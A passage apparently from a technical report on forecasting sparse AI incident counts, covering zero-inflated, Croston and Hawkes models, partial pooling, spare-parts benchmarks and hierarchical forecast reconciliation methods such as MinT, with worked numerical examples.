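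Either model can include a trend. The negative binomial model for autonomous vehicles estimated that recorded incidents rose by 44% roughly every 37 months. If that trend continued for another year, incidents would grow by about 12%, with a 95% range of 3% to 22%. The model covered the full period from 2014 and had no exposure term, so the estimated trend includes growth in the number of cars and in press coverage.

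#### Zero-inflated and hurdle models

Some cells are empty because no incident is possible. If no hospital uses a certain model family, its health care cell will have zero incidents however dangerous the model is. Zero-inflated models separate these zeros from the ones that occur by chance:

P(0) = π + (1 − π) × e^(−λ)

Here π is the probability that the cell is inactive, and λ is the rate if it is active. Hurdle models instead use one probability for whether any incident occurs and a separate distribution for how many occur if at least one does. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, tested a version in which a nonzero count is one plus a negative binomial variable.

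A large share of zeros doesn't by itself justify using these models, because a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.13 already predicts that 88% of months will be empty. A cell that is inactive half the time and averages 0.26 incidents in active months has the same overall mean, and 89% of its months will be empty. Over ten years, the two models predict about 105 and 106 empty months, a difference too small for any realistic amount of incident data to detect. Information from outside the database, such as whether any hospital has bought the product, is much more useful.

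#### Croston-type methods

Companies that stock spare parts have long had to forecast demand that is zero in most months. Croston's method, from 1972, estimates the average size of an order and the average interval between orders. It updates both averages by exponential smoothing, which moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new observation. Dividing the average size by the average interval gives the forecast.

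Suppose a cell averages 1.2 incidents in months that have any, and those months are five months apart. The forecast is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24 incidents a month. The next month with an incident comes ten months later and has only one. With a smoothing weight of 0.2, the size estimate becomes 1.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 1.16 and the interval becomes 5 + 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 6, so the new forecast is 1.16 / 6, or about 0.19 a month.

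The original method updates only when an incident occurs, so the forecast stays at 0.24 through months without incidents and falls only at the next one. For a retired model family, it would never fall. Later versions correct this by updating the probability of an incident every month.

Croston's method also gives a single number instead of a predictive distribution, so Damato and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Newer methods still forecast occurrence and size separately but give a full distribution for each. The split is most useful when sizes vary a lot, such as when a customer might order one part or 20. Distinct incidents usually arrive one at a time, so the split helps less in forecasting them.

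#### Self-exciting models

One incident can cause others. A fraudster may copy a scam from the news, and people may reuse a published method for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. Self-exciting models, also known as Hawkes processes, raise the rate after each incident and then let the increase fade:

rate now = background rate + sum over past incidents of jump × e^(−decay × time since the incident)

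The jump divided by the decay is the average number of further incidents that each incident triggers directly. With a background rate of two a month, a jump of 0.6 and a decay of 2 per month, each incident triggers an average of 0.3 others. Those can trigger more in turn, so the long-run average is 2 / (1 − 0.3), or about 2.9 incidents a month. As the number triggered per incident approaches one, the long-run average grows without limit, so a small error in estimating that number can cause a large error in the forecast.

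The model assumes that incidents occurring close together cause each other. They may instead have a common cause, such as the release of a new tool. A deliberate search by the AI Incident Database's editors, or duplicate entries in the OECD monitor, can also produce clusters that the model would wrongly treat as copycat incidents.

A cell with one incident every eight months provides far too little data to estimate the jump and the decay. A forecaster would have to fit the model to a large category, such as all impersonation scams, using event dates and leaving out entries found through deliberate searches.

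### Partial pooling

Partial pooling forecasts a cell's incident rate by combining the cell's own average with the average of all the cells, and gives more weight to the cell's own record as that record gets longer. For example, if a cell has had no incidents in eight quarters, using only its own average would mean forecasting zero forever, which is unreasonable when similar cells have had incidents. Using only the average of all the cells would ignore two years of evidence about this one.

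The usual model for counts has a gamma distribution for the rates across cells and a Poisson distribution for the incidents within each cell. The gamma distribution has two parameters, shape and rate, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate. With a shape of 2 and a rate of 4, the average cell has 2 / 4 = 0.5 incidents a quarter. This is the prior, the forecaster's estimate before looking at the individual cell, and it carries as much weight as a record of two incidents in four quarters. Updating it takes only addition:

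estimated rate = (2 + incidents in the cell) / (4 + quarters observed)

A cell with no incidents in eight quarters gets an estimate of 2 / 12 = 0.17 incidents a quarter. With three incidents in eight quarters, the estimate is 5 / 12 = 0.42, slightly above the cell's own average of 0.38 because the prior mean is higher. Under the same model, the number of incidents in the next quarter follows a negative binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each count.

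| Cell's record | Own average | Pooled estimate | Chance of none next quarter | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | None | 0.50 | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| 0 in 8 quarters | 0 | 0.17 | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| 3 in 8 quarters | 0.38 | 0.42 | 67% | 26% | 7% |
| 12 in 8 quarters | 1.50 | 1.17 | 33% | 35% | 32% |

The estimates for individual cells remain very uncertain. For the cell with no incidents, the 95% range for the true rate is 0.02 to 0.46 incidents a quarter.

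The prior can be estimated from the cells' own data. Suppose the cells' averages over eight quarters have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1875. If every cell had the same true rate, chance alone would produce a variance of 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625. The remaining 0.125 is the estimated variance of the true rates. A gamma distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125 has a shape of 0.5² / 0.125 = 2 and a rate of 0.5 / 0.125 = 4. If the cells' averages varied no more than expected by chance, the estimated variance of the true rates would be zero and every cell would get the same estimate.

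If the number of tasks is known, it replaces the number of quarters in the calculation. The prior might then count as two incidents in 4 million tasks, and the data from a cell with many tasks per quarter would outweigh it sooner than the data from a cell with few.

A more detailed model gives each sector, family and deployment level its own effect. Suppose the average cell has 0.13 incidents a month. If a sector has twice the average rate and a family has 1.5 times the average rate, their cell at an average deployment level has an expected 0.13 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.39 incidents a month. The model needs 22 such effects, and there is plenty of data to estimate most of them. A further adjustment for each cell allows for unusually safe or dangerous combinations, and is pulled towards zero in the same way.

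#### When pooling misleads

Partial pooling assumes that the cells are similar enough for data from one to improve the estimates for others. A new model family may violate that assumption, for example if it can take actions on a user's computer and the older families could only write text.

Suppose the new model family causes three incidents a quarter in a cell where the prior mean is 0.5. After one quarter, the estimate is (2 + 3) / (4 + 1) = 1.0. After a year at the same pace it is 1.75, and after two years it is 2.17, still 28% below the true rate. A prior can also be too high. One based on GPT-4o's harmful responses in self-harm conversations would have been far too high for the updated GPT-5.

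High incident counts can be a sign that the prior is wrong. Under the prior in this example, a cell has a 2.7% chance of three or more incidents in a quarter, so about nine of the 320 cells would reach that number each quarter by chance. One such cell is therefore weak evidence against the prior, but high counts in several of a new model family's cells at once are a good reason to stop pooling that family with the older ones.

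Another remedy is to include the possibility of a very different family in the prior. Suppose the forecaster gives 90% weight to the usual prior and 10% to a much wider one with a shape of 1, a rate of 0.25 and a mean of 4. After three incidents in the first quarter, the weight on the wide prior rises to 36%, and the estimate becomes about 1.8 instead of 1.0. If the new family is ordinary, the weight on the wide prior shrinks and the forecast loses little accuracy.

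Pooling can also make a dangerous cell look safer than it is. The cell in the table with 12 incidents in eight quarters averaged 1.5 a quarter, and pooling lowers its estimate to 1.17. This reduces the average error across many cells, because the highest counts are usually partly due to bad luck. But a hospital responsible for that one cell should also look at its unpooled record.

### Benchmarks

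Published tests of these methods mostly use sales and spare parts data, because few incident series are long enough. *fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant and compares 11 methods on four datasets. One dataset covers the Royal Air Force's monthly demand for 5,000 spare parts over seven years, and 90% of its values are zero, close to the 88% in the incident grid.

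The scores below measure the error in forecasts of a given quantile on that dataset, and lower is better. Demand should exceed the 97.5% quantile, for example, in only 2.5% of months.

| Method | 50% quantile | 97.5% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past counts used as the forecast distribution | 0.316 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| Best-fitting fixed distribution | 0.316 | 0.398 | 0.221 |
| Negative binomial with a smoothed mean | 0.316 | 0.407 | 0.215 |
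| Hurdle Poisson with smoothing | 0.316 | 0.396 | 0.241 |
| Gamma-Poisson, updated over time | 0.383 | 0.472 | 0.375 |
| Markov model with a normal distribution | 0.536 | 0.429 | 0.309 |

The two methods in the top rows ignore time, yet they do about as well as the more elaborate ones. Fixed distributions also did well on a dataset of car parts with only 24 months of history. The scores for the 50% quantile are identical, so median forecasts alone are almost useless for comparing the methods. The scores probably match because the methods forecast zero, which is the median for a part that gets no orders in nine months out of ten.

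The gamma-Poisson method did poorly in the benchmark, although it uses the same arithmetic as partial pooling. It updated each part's rate from that part's history alone. According to Damato and colleagues, its forecasts were often too close to a plain Poisson distribution to cover the highest demand. Spare parts often sell in batches, which a Poisson model doesn't allow for. The model suits distinct incidents better, but a forecaster who counts victims, or whose entries arrive in editorial batches, should expect the same failure and use a negative binomial within each cell.

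In *Intermittent time series forecasting*, Damato and colleagues used more than 40,000 series from five datasets to compare models fitted to each series separately with models trained on all the series in a dataset. The jointly trained models were generally better at forecasting the 80%, 90% and 95% quantiles. The best was TiDE, a fairly simple neural network. Some larger networks were less accurate, and their results varied more between training runs.

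The sparse Royal Air Force data were again an exception. Using past counts gave the best forecasts of the mean and of the 80% and 90% quantiles, even though the neural networks had 5,000 series to train on. An incident grid has 320 cells and far fewer events, so a neural network is even less likely to help. Past counts and a pooled gamma-Poisson model are sensible baselines, and any more complicated method should have to beat both on held-out data.

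### One joint model or separate forecasts

A hierarchical Bayesian model extends partial pooling to the whole grid. It estimates the effects of sectors, families and deployment levels together with the rates of all 320 cells. To forecast, it simulates a future count for every cell and adds these counts to get the other 175 series. Each simulated future adds up exactly, so the forecasts are coherent without reconciliation.

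This makes the joint model a direct alternative to forecasting each series separately and reconciling the results. Elgavish (2023), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Bayesian Modeling*, recommends separate forecasts when there are too many series to fit in one model in the time available. Electricity networks, for example, may have millions of series. With 495 series, computing time is a much weaker reason to forecast each one separately.

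There are good reasons to forecast the total and each category separately instead of using one joint model. The forecast for the total might come from a panel of experts and the one for transport from a regulator's crash data, and neither may be in a form that a joint model could use. Different levels may also need different models. The total has more than 40 incidents a month and may show a clear trend, while a typical cell has almost no visible pattern. A joint model also lets a mistake in one shared assumption affect every forecast.

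The assumption most likely to cause trouble is that cells are independent. If the model treats 320 cells as independent Poisson series with a combined mean of 500 incidents a year, the total has a standard deviation of 22 and a 95% range of about 456 to 544. But shared shocks, like errors in exposure, don't average out across cells. A shock that moves every rate up or down by 20% raises the standard deviation of the total to about 102 and widens the range to roughly 300 to 700. The forecasts for individual cells would look almost the same in both cases, so checking only the cells would not reveal the error.

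A coherent model can forecast the cells well and the total badly, as Zambon and colleagues' results on the M5 sales data show. They compared their own method, which forecasts 154 high-level series and divides the results among the products, with a neural network that forecasts the whole hierarchy coherently. The neural network's error was 6% larger than their method's for single products in single stores, but 3.6 times as large for total sales. Another coherent method, which used past sales as the forecast distribution, also did much better on individual products than on the total. Neither of these coherent methods is a hierarchical Bayesian model, but a forecaster with a joint model should still compare the model's total with a simple forecast made from the total series alone.

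## Reconciling point forecasts with linear methods

To get coherent forecasts for the 495 series in the example grid, a forecaster can forecast one level and derive the rest from it, or forecast every series and then adjust the forecasts. The second approach uses more of the data, but it requires estimating each forecast's accuracy, which is hard to do from sparse incident counts.

### Forecasting a single level

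Bottom-up forecasting adds up the forecasts for the cells. In the earlier example, where the base forecasts were 100 for the total and 60 and 30 for its two sectors, it replaces the 100 with 90. This discards the forecast from the total's own model, which may be the only forecast to show a trend. If all 320 cell forecasts are flat, their sum will be flat too.

Top-down forecasting keeps the total forecast of 100 and splits it between the sectors in fixed shares, usually historical ones. If two-thirds of past incidents were in the first sector, the sector forecasts become 66.7 and 33.3. This discards any information in the original sector forecasts, such as the effect of a new product launch in one sector.

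Middle-out forecasting starts from a level between the total and the most detailed series, adds those forecasts up to get the higher levels and divides them to get the lower ones. The ten sectors, with about four incidents a month each, are a natural starting point. But sectors and model families are both middle levels, so a forecaster who starts from one has to derive forecasts for the other from fixed shares. *Forecast Reconciliation in R* (Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026) points out that bottom-up, top-down and middle-out methods each use information from only one level and may miss useful information at the others.

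### The matrices S and G

The summing matrix, S, has one row per series and one column per cell, with a 1 where the series includes the cell and a 0 elsewhere. For a total and two sectors, the rows are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying S by sector counts of 60 and 30 gives 90, 60 and 30. In the incident grid, S has 495 rows and 320 columns.

Linear reconciliation methods all have the same form:

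ỹ = S G ŷ

Here ŷ is the list of base forecasts and ỹ is the list of reconciled ones. The matrix G combines all the base forecasts into one revised forecast per cell, and S then adds these up, so the result is always coherent. The methods differ only in G. For bottom-up, the rows of G are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which give the total forecast zero weight. For top-down with shares of two-thirds and one-third, the rows are (2/3, 0, 0) and (1/3, 0, 0), which give both sector forecasts zero weight.

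Most methods also require that

G S = I

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. Under this condition, forecasts that already add up stay as they are. Top-down breaks it, since it would turn coherent forecasts of 100, 50 and 50 into 100, 66.7 and 33.3.

The condition also ensures that the reconciled forecasts are unbiased, meaning not systematically too high or too low, if the base forecasts are. *Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026) shows that top-down forecasts can be unbiased, although many papers state that they never can. Its example has two series that always have the same expected value, so giving each half of the total introduces no bias, but incident shares are unlikely to be that stable.

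The base forecasts should be means, because medians don't add up. A cell that is empty in 88% of months has a median of zero, so the medians of 320 such cells sum to zero, even though the grid averages 41.7 incidents a month. *The Nixtlaverse* (Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case in the M5 sales data. A neural network trained to minimise absolute error, which favours medians, had the best average score on individual products, but its forecasts added up to only 70% of actual sales.

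### Least squares, weighted least squares and MinT

Ordinary least squares picks the coherent forecasts that are closest to the base forecasts. If a and b are the revised forecasts for the two sectors, the method minimises

(100 − a − b)² + (60 − a)² + (30 − b)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a + b = 160 and a + 2b = 130, so a is 63.3, b is 33.3 and the total is 96.7. For any set of series, the solution is G = (S′S)⁻¹S′, where ′ swaps a matrix's rows and columns and ⁻¹ denotes the inverse.

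This method needs no record of past errors, but it moves all three forecasts by 3.3 incidents, which is 3% of the total forecast and 11% of the smaller sector's.

Weighted least squares divides each squared change by the variance of that forecast's error, so that less certain forecasts move further. Under a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean, so a forecaster can use the forecast itself as the variance:

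(100 − a − b)² / 100 + (60 − a)² / 60 + (30 − b)² / 30

The gap between the total and the sum of the sectors is 10. The method divides it in the ratio 100 : 60 : 30, lowering the total by 5.3 and raising the sectors by 3.2 and 1.6. The reconciled forecasts are 94.7, 63.2 and 31.6. Only the ratios between the variances matter, so doubling all three variances would not change the reconciled forecasts.

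Minimum trace reconciliation, or MinT, also allows for correlated errors. It uses a matrix W, which has the variance of each base forecast's error on the diagonal and the covariances between errors elsewhere. *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization* (Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman, 2019) derived the G that minimises the total error variance across all the series.

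The derivation starts from the fact that the actual counts, y, add up. If G S = I, it follows that S G y = y, so the reconciled error is

y − ỹ = S G (y − ŷ)

The covariance matrix of this error is S G W G′ S′. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total variance that MinT minimises. The solution is

G = (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹

No other permitted choice gives a lower variance than this G. Any other choice can be written as G + D, where D is a matrix. Since G S = I and (G + D) S = I, D S = 0. The cross terms in the covariance of the revised cell forecasts are therefore zero, which leaves MinT's covariance plus D W D′, a term that can never reduce the variance. Ordinary least squares is the special case in which W is the identity matrix, and weighted least squares is the case in which W is diagonal.

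Correlations can change the answer noticeably. Suppose the variances are still 100, 60 and 30, but the errors in the total and first-sector forecasts have a correlation of 0.5. MinT then gives 94.6, 61.9 and 32.7. Errors that the total shares with the first sector cancel when the sector forecasts are subtracted from the total, so the remaining gap is weaker evidence that the first sector's forecast is wrong and stronger evidence that the second's is.

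#### Reconciliation as averaging

Averaging different forecasts of the same series gives the same results. The first sector has a direct forecast of 60 and an indirect one of 100 − 30 = 70. Ordinary least squares gives the direct forecast a weight of two-thirds and the indirect one a third, for an average of 63.3. Weighted least squares makes the weights inversely proportional to the variances. The direct forecast has a variance of 60 and the indirect one 100 + 30 = 130, so the weights are 130/190 and 60/190, and the average is 63.2.

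*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that MinT always gives each cell the weighted average of its candidate forecasts that has the smallest error variance, using a formula Bates and Granger published in 1969 for combining forecasts. In the incident grid, each cell has 176 distinct candidates: its own forecast and one for each of the 175 subtotals and totals.

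The weights make an adjustment easier to explain. Li and colleagues give the example of a retailer whose forecast for bottled water in one shop changes because of unrelated products elsewhere. A hospital could reasonably ask why its forecast rose after a transport model changed, and a list of weights would at least show how much of the rise came from each source.

### Sparse counts and negative forecasts

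Ordinary least squares can give impossible negative forecasts for small cells. Suppose the total forecast is 5 and the two parts are 6 and 0.3. The parts exceed the total by 1.3, so the method raises the total by 0.43 and lowers each part by the same amount, which takes the smaller part to −0.13.

| | Base forecast | Ordinary least squares | Variances equal to the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 5.43 | 5.58 |
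| Larger part | 6 | 5.57 | 5.31 |
| Smaller part | 0.3 | −0.13 | 0.27 |

The weighted version takes most of the difference from the larger part, so the smaller one stays positive. With one total and any number of parts, these weights never produce a negative forecast. They can produce one in a grid, where each cell counts toward several subtotals. Suppose a two-by-two grid has a forecast of 1 for every cell. If the subtotal forecasts are 0.1 each for the first row and first column, and 2 each for the second row and second column, the reconciled forecast for the cell in the first row and first column is −0.31.

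Accounting for covariances doesn't prevent negative forecasts. Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman (2022) warn in *Optimal Non-negative Forecast Reconciliation* that MinT can produce them even if every base forecast is zero or more. The simplest repair is to replace negative cells with zero and recompute the totals. In the table's example, this gives 5.57, 5.57 and 0. But replacing negatives with zero can only raise the total, and the increases can accumulate across hundreds of cells.

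A better repair is to repeat the minimisation with only values of zero or more allowed, which gives 5.5, 5.5 and 0. Both repairs forecast zero for the small cell, which is hard to believe if similar cells have had incidents. It is therefore better to use weights that suit small counts and keep the non-negative version as a safeguard. Neither method gives whole numbers or the probability of each count, which require distributional methods.

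### Estimating W

MinT's accuracy depends on W, and the incident grid has far too little data to estimate it. A covariance matrix for 495 series has 495 × 496 / 2 = 122,760 distinct entries, but five years of monthly data provide at most 60 errors per series, or 29,700 in all. A matrix estimated from 60 months also has no inverse, which the MinT formula requires. Even making it invertible would take more than 41 years of monthly data.

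Even 60 errors is optimistic, because if the models need the first three years for training, only 24 months remain for out-of-sample forecasts. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) notes that forecasters often use in-sample residuals instead. These are errors on the data used to fit the model, so they tend to be smaller than real forecast errors.

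There are several ways to simplify W, and *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind most of them.

| Choice of W | Assumption about the errors | Problem in the incident grid |
|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix (ordinary least squares) | Equal variances, no correlation | Moves a small cell as readily as the total |
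| Number of cells in each series | Equal variances in all cells, no correlation | A few cells have most of the incidents |
| Past error variance of each series | Different variances, no correlation | Empty cells look almost perfectly predictable |
| The forecasts themselves | Poisson variances, no correlation | Too small if incidents cluster |
| Full sample covariance | Enough data to measure every correlation | Has no inverse |
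| Shrunken covariance | Measured correlations are partly noise | Real correlations shrink too |

Variances estimated from past errors are especially likely to be too small in cells with no incidents. In the uneven version of the grid, 256 cells each average one incident every 31 months, so about 37 of them would have none in five years. If the forecast for such a cell was 0.03 incidents a month, its squared error was 0.0009 every month. The Poisson variance at that rate is 0.03, about 33 times larger. With weights based on past errors, reconciliation would hardly adjust the cell's forecast, as if it were nearly certain. Using the forecasts as variances avoids this, and a negative binomial variance would be better for cells where incidents cluster.

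Shrinkage is a compromise between the full matrix and a diagonal one:

W = δ × diagonal of the sample matrix + (1 − δ) × sample matrix

Shrinkage leaves the variances unchanged and multiplies every covariance by 1 − δ, so a measured correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.3 when δ = 0.5. The matrix has an inverse if δ is above zero and no variance is zero. *Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation for Urban Rail Transit Demand Prediction under Operational Disruptions* (2026) recommends shrinkage for a similar problem, a large and sparse set of trips between pairs of stations, although shrinkage adds some bias. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) reports that shrinkage estimators usually do best in comparisons.

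Shrinking all correlations towards zero is less suitable if the errors share a cause, such as a boom in AI use that no model predicted. Li and colleagues instead shrink towards a matrix in which one common factor affects each series to a different degree. This method needs only a few parameters per series, and it gave the lowest overall error of the four covariance estimates in both of their datasets. For incident data, a forecaster could start by using the forecasts as the error variances, and add a common factor if past forecasts for many series were too high or too low at the same time.

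### What the optimality results guarantee

Ordinary least squares reconciliation never increases the sum of squared errors across all the series, whatever the errors in the base forecasts, because it moves those forecasts to the nearest coherent point and the actual counts are also coherent. If the actual counts turn out to be 90, 60 and 30, the base forecasts of 100, 60 and 30 have a squared error of 100 and the reconciled ones have 66.7. Individual series can still get worse. In this example, both sector forecasts were right before reconciliation and are 3.3 too high afterwards.

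MinT has a stronger guarantee, but it requires unbiased base forecasts and a correct W. If both hold, reconciliation can't increase the error variance of any series. With independent errors and variances of 100, 60 and 30, the variances fall to 47, 41 and 25, so the least certain forecast improves most. Even under these ideal conditions, reconciliation improves totals much more than small cells. In the sparse example, the total's variance falls from 5 to 2.8, while the small part's falls by only about 3%.

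Nguyen and colleagues point out that the unbiasedness assumption requires each base forecast to use all the relevant information in the history of every series. A model fitted only to transport incidents fails this requirement if recent incidents in other sectors would help to predict transport incidents. Most published tests use base forecasts of this kind, so they violate the assumption that makes MinT optimal.

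Nguyen and colleagues simulated a total with two parts that depended on a hidden common factor, to separate the value of making forecasts add up from the value of sharing information between series. They compared ordinary least squares and MinT with their own method, information combination. It uses regression to predict each series from all the base forecasts, and its forecasts are automatically coherent. The figures below are sums of mean squared errors over the three series.

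| | Each forecast uses only its own history | One part's forecast also uses outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 8.600 | 7.776 |
| Ordinary least squares | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| MinT | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| Information combination | 8.484 | 3.952 |

MinT reduced the error by less than 1% when each forecast used only its own past, and by 44% when one forecaster knew the common factor in advance. For AI incidents, this suggests that a transport forecast informed by a regulator's crash data could improve the other forecasts in the grid more than any refinement of W, if the sectors share a cause. The simulation used the ideal weights for each method, which real forecasters have to estimate.

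### Gains and losses in tests

In tests on real data, reconciliation often improved forecasts at the finest level and made forecasts of the total worse. Nguyen and colleagues used 112 monthly series on Australian tourism. Li and colleagues used 23 daily series on electricity generation and 63 monthly series on unemployment, split by state and length of job search. The unemployment data, which cover 163 months, are the closest match to the incident grid because their categories cross. The table shows the change in error compared with the base forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

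| Method | Tourism, total | Tourism, regions | Unemployment, total | Unemployment, cells | Electricity, total | Electricity, sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | +59% | 0 | +71% | 0 | +29% | 0 |
| Ordinary least squares | +0.7% | −4.8% | +10.5% | −8.8% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| MinT with shrinkage | +16% | −5.7% | +29% | −10% | −0.3% | −2.7% |

The tourism figures are mean squared errors and the others are root mean squared errors, so a small percentage change looks about twice as large for tourism. If MinT's assumptions held, no series should get worse on average. The large losses in accuracy for the totals therefore suggest that W was badly estimated, that the base forecasts were biased, or both. Bottom-up was the worst choice for the total in all three datasets.

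More complicated methods can increase error. Information combination with shrunken coefficients cut the error by 6% for the tourism total and 14% for regions, but a related regression without shrinkage more than quadrupled the average error across levels. That dataset had at least 120 months of history for 112 series. With 60 months and 495 series, an unrestricted regression would have no unique solution.

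Sprangers and colleagues reconciled forecasts for all 42,840 series in the M5 sales data and concluded that reconciliation "redistributes error rather than consistently reducing it". They work at Nixtla, which makes the software they tested. They used a single 28-day test period. One set of base forecasts was nearly unbiased, and reconciliation changed its errors by less than 4%. Another set had a badly biased total, and a diagonal version of MinT reduced the total's scaled error from 2.16 to 0.61 and the average error over all series from 1.48 to 1.32. Bottom-up reconciliation reduced the total's error to 1.72 but raised the average to 1.65.

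If the model for the total has the better record, a forecaster can hold its forecast fixed. *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* (2022) describes a method that leaves chosen forecasts unchanged and adjusts the others. Fixing the total at 100 in the first example and splitting the gap by variance gives 66.7 and 33.3. The method did best when the lower-level series were noisy, as incident cells are. But fixing the total also keeps any error in its forecast, so the choice should depend on past accuracy.

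#### One bad forecast

Another weakness of squared error is that one very bad base forecast can spoil many good ones. For example, a grid has two rows and two columns, and every cell should be 10. The forecasts for the total, rows, columns and three of the cells are correct, but the forecast for the fourth cell is 40. Ordinary least squares reduces the 40 to 23.3, but it also lowers two of the correct cells to 3.3, raises the third to 13.3 and moves the total from 40 to 43.3.

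Wang and colleagues replace the squared changes with measures that penalise large changes less steeply, such as absolute values. In the example, minimising the sum of absolute changes moves the bad cell to 10 and changes nothing else. In their simulations, absolute values with equal weights, which require no estimate of W, gave good medium- and long-range forecasts, sometimes the best of any method.

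This could help with editorial batches, such as the Kosovo entries that inflated one category for a quarter. But the algorithm cannot distinguish a jump in a cell's forecast caused by such a batch from one caused by a product becoming more dangerous. In the second case, it would override the only model whose forecast reflected the change. A forecaster should check the reason for a large adjustment before accepting it.

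### Months, quarters and years

Monthly forecasts should add up to quarterly and annual ones, and the same formulas apply. If the three are forecast separately, each series has 12 + 4 + 1 = 17 forecasts per year. In S, the months replace the cells, the quarters are the subtotals, and the year is the total.

Suppose an annual model predicts 60 incidents in a sector, while quarterly models predict 12, 12, 13 and 13, which add up to 50. If each forecast's variance is set equal to the forecast itself, reconciliation lowers the annual forecast to 54.5 and raises the quarterly forecasts to about 13.1, 13.1, 14.2 and 14.2.

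Combining time scales is useful because each shows different features of the data. A typical cell is empty in 88% of months but has about 1.6 incidents a year, so a trend is easier to see in annual counts. Monthly counts show a sudden change sooner. But five years of data contain only five annual totals, and *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024) warns that estimating W isn't always feasible for complex hierarchies and long horizons. Weighting by the number of months in each period (12 for a year, 3 for a quarter and 1 for a month) avoids estimating W.

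Cross-temporal reconciliation makes forecasts add up across both categories and time. The incident grid has 495 × 17 = 8,415 forecasts for one year. Their full covariance matrix has more than 35 million distinct entries, so only simple weights are practical. Girolimetto and colleagues provide software that handles both kinds of constraint together and can keep forecasts non-negative or hold some of them fixed.

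Forecasts at all time scales have to use the same data vintage and the same correction for late entries. Otherwise, incomplete recent months may appear as a fall in incidents in the monthly model, and reconciliation will pass part of that false fall on to the annual forecast.

### Errors that add up

Reconciliation can only correct errors that stop the forecasts from adding up. Suppose the forecast for each cell is wrong by some amount, and b is the list of those amounts. If the subtotals and total are wrong by the corresponding sums, the error across all series is S b. Reconciliation turns it into

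S G S b = S (G S) b = S b

because G S = I. The error comes out exactly as it went in. This is true for ordinary least squares, weighted least squares and MinT, however well anyone estimates W.

Chance variation is one such error. If a cell has one more incident than expected, so does every total that includes it. This limits how much reconciliation can improve a small cell. Suppose a cell's expected count is 0.13 a month and the forecast is 0.18. The mean squared error is 0.13 from chance plus 0.05² = 0.0025 from the wrong forecast. Correcting the forecast completely would reduce the mean squared error by about 2%.

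Under-reporting can cause errors that reconciliation does not correct. Suppose two sectors each have 100 real incidents a year, but the database records 50 from the first and 5 from the second. Models fitted to the records could correctly predict 50, 5 and a total of 55 recorded incidents. These forecasts are coherent, so reconciliation leaves them unchanged. But they understate the real incidents in the two sectors by factors of 2 and 20, and make the first sector look ten times as dangerous as the second.

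If all the forecasts are of recorded incidents, a gap between them doesn't show how many incidents went unrecorded. For example, if the model for the total predicts 60 instead of 55, the weighted method gives 57.4 for the total and 52.2 and 5.2 for the two sectors. The forecasts add up again, but the first sector's is still ten times the second's. Methods that drop the condition G S = I, such as information combination, can learn to correct a persistent bias in past forecasts. But they estimate that bias by comparing forecasts with recorded counts, so they can't detect incidents that nobody recorded.

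Reconciliation can make forecasts worse when some count recorded incidents and others count real ones. Suppose a new reporting law reveals all 100 incidents in the second sector, while the forecasts for the first sector and the total still describe database records. The base forecasts are then 55 for the total, 50 for the first sector and 100 for the second. If each forecast's variance is set equal to the forecast itself, reconciliation changes them to 80.5, 26.8 and 53.7, which cuts the only correct forecast of real incidents almost in half. A forecaster should therefore convert every base forecast to the same quantity first, either by estimating how many of the 100 incidents would have reached the database or by scaling the other forecasts up to real incidents.

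## Reconciling whole distributions of counts

The linear methods produce expected counts that add up, but many decisions depend on the probability of a particular count or range of counts. A hospital may want to know the chance of having no incidents in a quarter, while an insurer may want to know the chance of three or more. Reconciling those probabilities requires methods designed for whole numbers.

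### Where linear methods break down

Forecasters usually get probabilities from a linear method by assuming normally distributed errors around the reconciled means. This works well enough for the total of 41.7 incidents a month, but badly for a typical cell with 0.13. A normal distribution with a mean and variance of 0.13 puts 36% of its probability below zero. It also makes high counts far too rare. The chance of two or more incidents is 0.8% under a Poisson distribution, but only about 0.007% under the normal distribution, even when we treat every value above 1.5 as two or more.

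Replacing the negative values with zero raises the cell's mean from 0.13 to 0.22, so 320 such cells would add up to 70 incidents a month instead of 42. In *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series*, Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu (2022) tried a similar fix on forecasts of car-part sales and syphilis cases, cutting off each distribution at zero. These forecasts scored worse than those that kept the negative values.

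Rounding can break coherence. *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (Zhang, Panagiotelis and Kang, 2023) gives the example of two series with forecasts of 0.4 each and a total of 0.8. These add up until they are rounded to 0, 0 and 1.

A distribution over cell counts and their total is coherent if it gives zero probability to outcomes where the counts don't add up to the total. Suppose each of two cells can have either no incident or one, so the total can be 0, 1 or 2. There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, but only four add up. Multiplying separate forecasts for the two cells and the total generally gives some probability to all 12, including impossible outcomes such as no incident in either cell and a total of two.

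### Conditioning

Conditioning keeps only the outcomes that add up and rescales their probabilities so that they sum to one. For two cells with a and b incidents, the reconciled probability is

p(a, b) = p₁(a) × p₂(b) × p_T(a + b) / Z

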